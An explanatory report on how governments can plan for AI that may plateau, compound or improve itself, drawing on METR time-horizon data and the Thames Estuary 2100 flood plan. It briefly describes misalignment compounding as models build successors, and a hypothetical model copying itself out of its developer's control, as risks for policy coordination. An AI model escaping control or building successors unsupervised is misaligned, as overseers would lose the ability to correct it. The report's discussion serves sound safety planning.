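# How institutions can plan when AI may plateau, compound or improve itself

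## Three trajectories for AI capability, and why early evidence fits all of them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do longer and harder work each year, and nobody knows how far or how fast they will keep improving. Governments, companies and regulators still have to plan. A power station, a tax reform or a new supervisory body can take years to set up, and its usefulness depends on what AI systems can do by then. A trajectory is the course that AI capability takes over several years, and this section considers three. On a plateau, the best systems stop improving much, while existing capabilities keep spreading. With human-directed compounding, AI does much of the research and speeds it up, while people choose the goals and judge the results. With recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and develop their own successors without people steering the work.

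Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described these possibilities in *When AI builds itself*, an essay dated 4 June 2026. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The essay gives a mechanism for each trajectory. Favaro and Clark can see work inside the company that outsiders cannot, but their employer also has a large financial stake in which trajectory AI follows.

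### The three futures and their risks

AI capability could plateau for several reasons. Returns to scale may diminish, so that each further increase in data and computing power ("compute") brings a smaller improvement. Favaro and Clark suggest that scaling may be unable to produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea comparable to the Transformer, the architecture behind all of today's leading models. Chip factories, electricity grids or network links may also take too long to build, or an outside shock may cut the supply of chips or power. These causes differ for a planner, who can better estimate when a power shortage will end than when someone will have the missing idea.

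If AI capability plateaus, the dangers come from systems that already exist. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence effort, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and defenders now have more trouble patching flaws in time than finding them. Favaro and Clark also expect that a company of 100 people will increasingly do the work of 1,000, even if capability stops improving. Still, they think a plateau would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

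Human-directed compounding depends on people and AI dividing the work, as an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

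Favaro and Clark think that if such work became normal, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same productivity could let an authoritarian government watch its whole population, or a small group run influence operations that tailor manipulation to each person. Somebody would also have to check the output, and the tools to check that much do not yet exist.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Clark's picture of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. People would move to oversight and validation. The pace would depend on the supply of compute and how quickly the systems found more efficient algorithms. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement helped the search for the next one by more than the remaining improvements got harder to find.

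The gravest risk here is loss of control. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and Favaro and Clark fear that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. They add that people may fail to build the tools that would show which trajectory they are on, which would weaken any plan that relies on warning signs. They do not estimate how many years any of the futures would take, and write only that the two faster ones would "leave far less room for preparation". Much of life outside the laboratory would change slowly in any of these futures, because no amount of intelligence can show in advance what a drug does over decades of use.

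Favaro and Clark judged that the world is probably heading into human-directed compounding. They included the plateau "for completeness" and did not think it likely, since by their account every capability they can measure has followed the same curve without bending. Readers have reason to be wary of this ranking. Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when the essay appeared (Fortune, 2026), and a plateau is the outcome its investors would least welcome. A critical commentary, *RSI Is the New AGI*, goes further and describes science-fiction scenarios as a good way to scare people or raise money. However, Favaro and Clark also want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, a position unlikely to appeal to investors. Evidence that outsiders can inspect is a better test, and the best-known example is a measure called the time horizon.

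### Time horizons and their trend

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a given success rate. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

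A horizon of 12 hours measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The measure covers only self-contained tasks that a program can score, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Somebody who knows the code well would often need much less time.

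According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Favaro and Clark use a figure of roughly four months, which is close to the 131-day estimate. They write that Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024 and that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later.

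The growth rate seems less sensitive to the method than any single horizon is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well, but he could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

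A different objection concerns how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, within this easier range, which may explain some of the fast growth since then. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty again rises almost evenly, so the later growth needs another explanation.

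One possibility is a temporary boost. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The compute used for it can grow much faster than total compute only while it is a small share of the total. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizable. Progress would still be exponential, but the slowdown's first months would look just like the start of a plateau.

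### Why a curve that will flatten looks exponential at first

Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached. Suppose that the time horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, which is a factor of 8 per year. After t years an exponential gives

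H(t) = 12 × 8^t

and a logistic curve with ceiling K and the same initial growth gives approximately

H(t) = K / (1 + (K/12 − 1) × 8^(−t)).

A ceiling of 2,000 hours is about one year of full-time human work. For comparison, the table also shows a ceiling of 200 hours, or five working weeks.

| Years from start | Exponential (hours) | Logistic, ceiling 2,000 hours | Logistic, ceiling 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
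| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| 2 | 768 | 557 | 161 |
| 3 | 6,144 | 1,511 | 194 |

The exponential and the 2,000-hour curve differ by 4% after one year, by a factor of 1.4 after two and by a factor of 4 after three. Measurements of single models are far less precise than this. In spring 2026 METR could put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a wider gap than the one between the two curves after three years. Even the 200-hour ceiling would be hard to detect from one model after a year, because an interval that wide could include both the 68 hours expected under that ceiling and the 96 hours expected under the exponential.

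The interval is so wide because few tasks were left that the models failed. METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model to set an upper bound on its time horizon, and it warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long people would take on the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, the source of the 12-hour figure, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

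The doubling time is estimated from a series of models, so it should show a bend sooner than any single model's horizon. On the 2,000-hour curve, it lengthens from 4 months to 4.2 after one year and to 5.5 after two. But estimates of the doubling time are also noisy. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations used mostly the same models. The first-year slowdown of 5% would be too small to distinguish from this noise. The second-year slowdown would be large enough to see, but estimating it requires several models, which companies release over many months. Confirmation would probably come in the third year, when the curve had covered much of the distance to its ceiling.

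METR's researchers reject a logistic fit for the present data because they have seen no slowing. They add that fitting only the left side of the curve gives "wildly different asymptotes" after small changes in the data. Both points are right, and together they greatly weaken the argument that a plateau is unlikely because the curve has not bent. The lack of a bend rules out a plateau that has already begun, but it is almost no evidence against one that begins in 2028.

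Evidence about what could cause a plateau is more useful here than another measurement of capability. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. They also looked for causes of a plateau and saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that they had no confidence in this conclusion, having changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

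### Human bottlenecks and the question of judgement

The difference between human-directed compounding and recursive self-improvement lies in the part of the work that people keep. A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much that part matters. If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole work goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

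If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project ten times faster (p = 0.8, s = 10), those 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times. Anthropic has already encountered this kind of limit. When its staff began to produce far more code with Claude, human code review became the new bottleneck.

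The cap is very sensitive to the last few per cent of the work. If people keep a tenth of the work, the limit is 10 times, and if they keep a hundredth, it is 100 times. Favaro and Clark think that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would put the limit above 11. The law assumes a fixed job, but in practice researchers use cheap AI labour for work they would otherwise have left undone, and they find ways around bottlenecks, so real organisations may do better or worse than the formula. The formula still shows why a planner should care whether AI systems are acquiring judgement, because at p = 1 people no longer limit the speedup and only s, which depends on compute, does.

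The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a research session in a poor direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement may be real, but a model that can correct poor decisions is still some way from one that can lead a research programme.

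METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concern AI R&D, the research and engineering used to make new AI systems. The new suite has more open-ended and much longer tasks. Growth on tasks that a program can check remains exponential, according to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

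Data from AI developers' own work are less impressive than benchmark results, and they can also be read in several ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

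Agents look less capable when held to a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from the units, since METR bases its task lengths on the time a newcomer needs, and an expert may need as little as a tenth of that. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four.

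Someone who expects a plateau can argue that judgement and messy work are where scaling stops helping. Someone who expects human-directed compounding can read the same figures as that trajectory already under way, with agents taking over more of the work while people stay in charge. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement can point out that the success rate on the shorter OpenAI tasks doubled in seven months, and that AI systems have acquired other skills they once lacked, such as explaining a joke. Human-directed compounding is the best-supported description of late 2026, but the figures are much weaker evidence about which trajectory comes next.

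### Changes of trajectory, and some terms for planning

The trajectories can also follow one another. Human-directed compounding becomes recursive self-improvement if AI systems take over choosing the goals. A limited supply of chips may then cause self-improvement to level off at a much higher capability than today's. A plateau may end abruptly when someone finds the missing idea. A plan designed for only one trajectory could therefore fail even if that trajectory holds for the next two years.

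A deliberate slowdown would make the evidence even harder to interpret. If the leading developers agreed to train more slowly or kept their best models to themselves, the public series of time horizons would flatten just as it would with diminishing returns, because METR's chart covers only public models. Institutions would need to respond differently in the two cases, since capability could jump as soon as the companies ended a deliberate slowdown, but not if returns were truly exhausted. Figures on compute and unreleased models would help distinguish the two, because developers facing diminishing returns use more compute for little gain, while those slowing down deliberately use less or withhold the resulting models.

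Well-informed people interpret this evidence very differently. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones, while Naam thinks the forecasts behind such dates no longer reflect real work. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI R&D in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He points out that small changes in acceleration move the dates a great deal. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

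Planning researchers call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. A signal is a measurement whose value makes one trajectory more likely than another. The doubling time of the horizon is a signal, though a slow one. A trigger is a value of a signal, agreed in advance, at which a stated action begins, such as a doubling time that has stayed above eight months for a year. A robust action is one that does acceptably well on every trajectory considered. Faster software patching is a plausible candidate, since AI systems will keep finding flaws on all three trajectories.

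A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and having it work. It determines how early the measure's trigger must come. If horizons double every four months, a measure with a two-year lead time begins to work when horizons are 64 times as long as they were on the day of the decision.

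## The Thames Estuary flood plan as a model of planning under deep uncertainty

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, keeps storm tides out of London. A replacement would take around 30 years to plan and build, and nobody knows how high the sea will be by then. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for this problem called Thames Estuary 2100. It was the first British strategy for tidal flooding with recommendations for a range of climate futures. The Agency laid out several sequences of measures and set dates for choosing between them. It moves the dates when new evidence comes in.

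The Thames Barrier works together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. Upstream, the walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the barrier when a North Sea storm would drive the water over them. Downstream, the walls must withstand storm tides without the barrier's help. As the sea rises, ordinary tides will also come near the top of the upstream walls, so the Agency will have to close the barrier more often. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and obstruct shipping. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Agency's ten-year monitoring review, puts the manageable limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls would allow the Agency to leave the gates open for more tides and so extend the existing barrier's life.

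### The range of sea-level rise and the choice of measures

The Environment Agency designed the plan for a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but made it adaptable to as much as 2.7 metres, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Agency's summary of its first five-year review. For the ten-year review, the Agency used the highest of the UK's 2018 climate projections, which the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) puts at up to 1.15 metres by 2100. Because the plan could adapt to this higher figure, the Agency could keep it and adjust its dates.

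The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the end of the century. The Agency could upgrade the existing barrier, alone or with four marshland areas to store flood water. It could also build a new barrier with one set of gates further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. These four options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The other three add locks for ships and a second set of gates, at either of the new sites or at the existing barrier. They cost more, and current projections do not yet justify them.

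The Agency nevertheless expects to need gates with locks by 2120, whichever option it picks first. It could add the second set of gates later, either to a single-gate barrier at Long Reach or to the present barrier after further improvements. Much later, the Agency might convert the barrier into a permanently closed barrage. The first choice therefore still lets the Agency move to the next measure if the sea rises more than expected.

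The table compares the main deadlines in the original plan with those in force now.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choice of barrier option | 2050 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Chosen barrier option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

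Owners must raise the walls to the same heights even when these dates move. An engineer can therefore design a wall without knowing which climate projection will prove right, and new evidence about the sea changes only the deadline for the work.

Keeping several options open requires money and land. Land along the estuary is scarce, so the Environment Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it has chosen one. It has marked out search areas of four square kilometres at Long Reach and seven at Gravesend Reach. The Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* sets 2030 as the date for a land plan, ten years before the choice is due. Without such a plan, somebody could build on the only suitable site for an option that still appeared to be available.

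### What the Agency monitors and what the review moved

The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten indicators include sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier operations, and the people and property at risk. At Southend, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

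This acceleration did not by itself cause the earlier deadlines. Ten years of experience had corrected the estimates of lead time more than the estimates of the hazard. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea is rising about as fast as the original planners anticipated, so the 2070 date did not change. The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved earlier because of the number of barrier closures. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Agency moved the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval before construction. It also increased the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

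The number of barrier closures is harder to interpret than sea level. The Agency closed the barrier four times in the 1980s, 35 times in the 1990s and more than 100 times between 2000 and early 2014, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. But of the 43 closures in the winter of 2013–14 up to 18 February, 38 were for river floods after heavy rain. The number also depends on the Agency's policy. From 2035 it will stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, and it hopes better forecasts will reduce precautionary closures, so the number could fall while the sea keeps rising.

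The current dates may still be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than expected. The IET, an engineering institution, draws on the same newspaper report and gives a cost of at least £20 billion. The Agency's published deadline remains 2070. But if a replacement takes 30 years, having one by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and the deadline for having one by 2050 passed in 2020.

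In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the Agency for a "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that London got its first barrier 31 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. The Agency replies that it already plans for the higher scenario and that a decision by 2040 leaves enough time. That reply is sound if the existing barrier lasts until 2070, but the Agency's officials now reportedly doubt that it will.

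### Robust decision making and adaptive pathways

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method called robust decision making at RAND, an American research organisation. Conventional planners predict the future and then choose the best action for it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says that conventional planning leads either to gridlock, when people cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, when they agree on a wrong one. Robust decision making instead starts with a proposed strategy and looks for futures where that strategy would fail.

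The analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available measures and the quantities that nobody can predict. They build a computer model that connects these, and run the strategy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the unpredictable quantities. Then they look for conditions that the failures have in common. The decision-makers change the strategy to deal with those conditions and run it again. They still have to judge which of the remaining failures they can accept.

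As a simplified example, suppose that the Thames Barrier stops giving enough protection in 2050, 2060, 2070 or 2080, and that a replacement takes 20, 25, 30 or 35 years. Combining these illustrative values gives 16 futures. The new barrier is ready in time in 12 of them if the Agency decides in 2030, but in only 8 if it decides in 2040. The 2040 decision is too late in every future where the old barrier lasts only until 2050, and in most where it lasts until 2060, so the Agency should study how fast the barrier is wearing out before it settles on 2040. The 8 failures out of 16 do not mean a 50% chance of failure, because the analyst chose which values to include. A full analysis would also consider the drawbacks of deciding early, such as committing to a site that later turns out to be the wrong one.

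Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the second method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, planners identify the conditions under which it will stop being good enough and estimate the earliest and latest dates at which those conditions could occur. They then list the measures that would still be available at that point. The result resembles a metro map, in which each line is a measure that eventually ends and each station is a place where planners can change to another. A good first measure keeps many later options open. For every change, planners also choose a signal to watch and set the trigger early enough for the next measure to be ready.

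The Thames plan is close to such a map. Raising the upstream walls keeps barrier closures within the limit and leads to a choice of four barrier options around 2070. Owners can raise the walls again by 2090. Engineers could build them higher still, but that line ends because a third round would change the riverside too much and Londoners would probably not accept it. Every route then leads to gates with locks. A mistake in estimating when one line ends affects the others, since worn gates bring forward the barrier decision and the need for land.

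### A worked example of regret

Neither method requires a particular rule for choosing between strategies, but a common one is minimax regret. A strategy's regret on a given trajectory is its loss minus the loss of the best available strategy on that trajectory. The planner picks the strategy whose largest regret across all trajectories is smallest.

The table applies the rule to three ways of preparing for AI. The losses are invented and have no unit. Regrets are in brackets.

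| Strategy | Plateau | Human-directed compounding | Recursive self-improvement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Full preparation now | 30 (30) | 25 (10) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Staged preparation | 8 (8) | 15 (0) | 50 (10) | 10 |

Waiting loses nothing if AI plateaus, but it loses 60 more than full preparation if AI recursively improves itself. Full preparation wastes 30 if AI plateaus. Staged preparation, which means taking cheap steps now and beginning the expensive ones when a trigger fires, is never more than 10 worse than the best strategy, so it has the smallest worst-case shortfall of the three.

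The result depends on when the trigger fires. If it fires too late, the early steps help little, and staging might lose 90 under recursive self-improvement. That would raise its regret to 50, and full preparation, with a regret of 30, would be the better choice. The two strategies tie when staging loses 70, so a planner who favours staging has to show that the trigger will fire early enough to keep the loss below 70.

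Minimax regret uses no probabilities, which suits deep uncertainty, but a planner can still work out what someone who prefers to wait must believe. Suppose that only a plateau and recursive self-improvement were possible. Compared with staging, waiting has a loss 8 lower on the plateau and 50 higher under self-improvement. Waiting then has the lower expected loss only if the chance of self-improvement is below 8/58, or about 14%. People who disagree about the forecast can at least discuss whether the chance is that low.

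The rule also has a well-known flaw in that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Adding a drastic measure with losses of 200, 150 and 0 to the original table lowers the best loss under recursive self-improvement from 40 to 0. This raises the largest regret of staging to 50 and that of full preparation to 40. Full preparation now wins, although its losses and those of staging have not changed. The list of options therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the losses.

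### Warning time must exceed lead time

A staged plan works only if the warning time between the trigger and the need for the measure is longer than the measure's lead time. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 11 centimetres in 30 years, the lead time for a barrier, so the Agency could start work when the sea is 11 centimetres below the critical level. If the rise then doubled in speed, the sea would reach that level in 15 years, and the barrier would be 15 years late. A careful planner sets the trigger earlier to allow for this.

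For a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, the warning time W is

W = D × log₂(H₂ / H₁),

where D is the doubling time, H₁ is the horizon at which the trigger fires and H₂ is the horizon at which the measure must work. Suppose that a government wants a measure in place before horizons reach 2,000 hours and begins when they reach 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, it has about 30 months. With METR's faster estimate of 89 days, it has fewer than 22. A measure that takes two years would be ready in the first case and late in the second.

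The interval between measurements also reduces warning time. Sea level rose less than 2 centimetres in the five years between the Environment Agency's reviews. The Agency planned its latest review for 2025 and added a summary to the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), in August 2026. Such a delay hardly matters for sea-level rise, but if AI time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year between reviews.

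### How far the model carries over to AI

AI can change faster than the estuary, and its signals are also harder to obtain. Anyone can check a tide gauge, but competing companies hold the best evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. The Agency's first indicator also measures the hazard itself, whereas a benchmark score only approximates what a model can do in a laboratory or a power station.

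AI developers can also react to the plan, which the sea cannot. If a government announced that strict rules would begin at a certain test result, a developer could delay the test, release a model that scores just below the line, or hurry to finish its work before the rules applied. The choice of trigger would then change the signal. The count of barrier closures has a mild form of this problem, since the Agency can reduce it by changing its own practice. An AI regulator would need several signals that no single company controls, and some right to inspect unreleased models.

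Planners also know much less about what level of AI capability should worry them. The barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year, and engineers can calculate the sea level at which that protection ends. Nobody can yet calculate the AI time horizon at which an existing safeguard would stop working. The government scenarios for 2030 cover several trajectories but don't identify that point.

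The Thames plan's way of keeping options open is easier to copy. Before deciding whether to require licences, a government could obtain legal powers to inspect models, hire people who can test them and reserve computing capacity for the tests. Like the rights to land at Long Reach, these steps cost money whatever happens, but they shorten the lead time of a larger measure. They would need secure funding, which even the Thames plan lacks. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, a letter to the environment secretary, asked for a statutory footing in spatial planning and a long-term funding solution. It also asked for a review of defences owned by third parties, because the Agency depends on many landowners to raise their walls on time.

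### Two proposals for AI from 2026

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to plan for AI much as defence ministries plan for war, by preparing for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on their probabilities. The report concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers checked and revised the text.

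Their recommendations include contingency plans for early arrival, explicit triggers for reassessment and much faster monitoring, since annual assessments would be too slow if such systems appeared in the late 2020s. Their example triggers are an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either event should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

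However, a reassessment can itself take months, and the examples do not include an action or a lead time. If horizons double every four months, they grow from 80 hours (two working weeks) to 2,000 in about 19 months. A government that reassessed its assumptions when horizons reached 80 hours and then began a two-year measure would be too late. The 50% trigger also needs a definition, because two officials could look at the same data and disagree about whether it was close. OpenAI's success rates for its agents, for instance, do not show what share of its research AI has automated.

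Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should follow changes in AI capability, while workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes once they appear. Waiting to adjust workforce policy is safe only if governments can expand support faster than people lose work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if the shortest credible forecasts, of one to four years, are right.

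*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) does tie its triggers to stated actions. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, and public bodies would revise their arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested the framework empirically. Automatic suspension would be disruptive if a faulty measurement triggered it, so the false alarm rate would be one of the first things to measure.

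Mengesha is more concerned with coordination between organisations. The leading developers have their own triggers, but these mostly govern decisions inside one company. If a model copied itself out of a developer's control but failed to improve itself, the developer, cloud providers and government agencies would need to act together, perhaps without ever having discussed how. Each has reason to underinvest in preparation, because it bears the cost of slowing down or keeping staff in reserve while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha also cites experiments with climate games in which players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

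As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state the actions to be taken, the thresholds that trigger them and the resources available. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts between plans before a crisis. Good plans might earn a company access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own threshold was reached could forfeit a bond.

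The registry would address a weakness that the Thames plan shares, since changing a date in the Agency's plan does not raise walls that other people own. But the registry is still a proposal, and a company that loses money when it misses its own trigger would have a reason to set the trigger high or describe it vaguely. The authority would also have to judge plans for events that have never happened, while the companies that wrote them hold much of the technical knowledge. Drills could provide some early evidence, for instance by showing whether several plans rely on the same few experts or whether one company's response depends on data that another will not share.

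## Government scenarios for 2030 from the OECD and the United Kingdom

Mengesha's registry would need a set of futures for organisations to plan against, and two public bodies have already written such sets for 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published one in February 2026. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published the other in June. Neither body estimates how likely its futures are.

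### How the OECD paper arrives at four classes of future

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible futures by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The working paper does not represent the OECD's official view. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed AI experts and asked how each driver of progress might change. They also extrapolated past trends, mainly to put numbers on scenarios they had built in other ways.

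Since 2010, the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Scaling at the present rate looks feasible until around 2030, when a single training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 did. Power supply would then begin to slow growth.

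However, nobody knows how much the extra compute will improve AI's capabilities. The link between compute and capability is a pattern in past data and could weaken. Rewarding models for correct reasoning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and the gains may not carry over to other work. Even the evidence on how much AI helps programmers is contradictory. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that programmers completed 26% more tasks with AI. Another trial found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster.

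Hobbs and colleagues describe AI systems using the OECD's nine AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human-level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory (a single indicator). They scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Separate scores are useful because planners care about different abilities. Someone planning for care homes, for example, needs to know much more about physical manipulation than about creativity.

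If progress stalls, all nine scores are unchanged in 2030. AI systems handle short, clearly described tasks, and people still write detailed prompts and check the results. If progress slows, the score for language rises to 4, and the scores for social interaction, problem solving and metacognition rise to 3. The systems become useful assistants, but people still define the tasks and review important decisions.

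If progress continues, AI can do many digital professional tasks that would take a person a month. It works from people's general directions but still learns poorly from experience. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own plans when circumstances change. Robots handle complex tasks in many industries, though most still lag behind human workers.

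The table shows the 50% time horizons that AI would reach by mid-2030 if progress stalled or slowed.

| Type of task | Progress stalls | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 1 day | More than 1 month |
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Using a computer for a set goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |

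The figures for stalling are double the 2025 values. For slowing, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling takes 30% longer, apparently compared with the previous one. If the software horizon starts at two hours and first doubles in seven months, the next four doublings take about 9, 12, 15 and 20 months. The horizon would then reach about 50 hours by mid-2030, close to the two days in the table.

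The software figures soon went out of date. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, is already above the 4 hours given for the stalling class in 2030. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview already includes the value for the slowing class. AI may still plateau, but in software the plateau would be higher than the paper describes, so planners who use the stalling class should raise its starting point.

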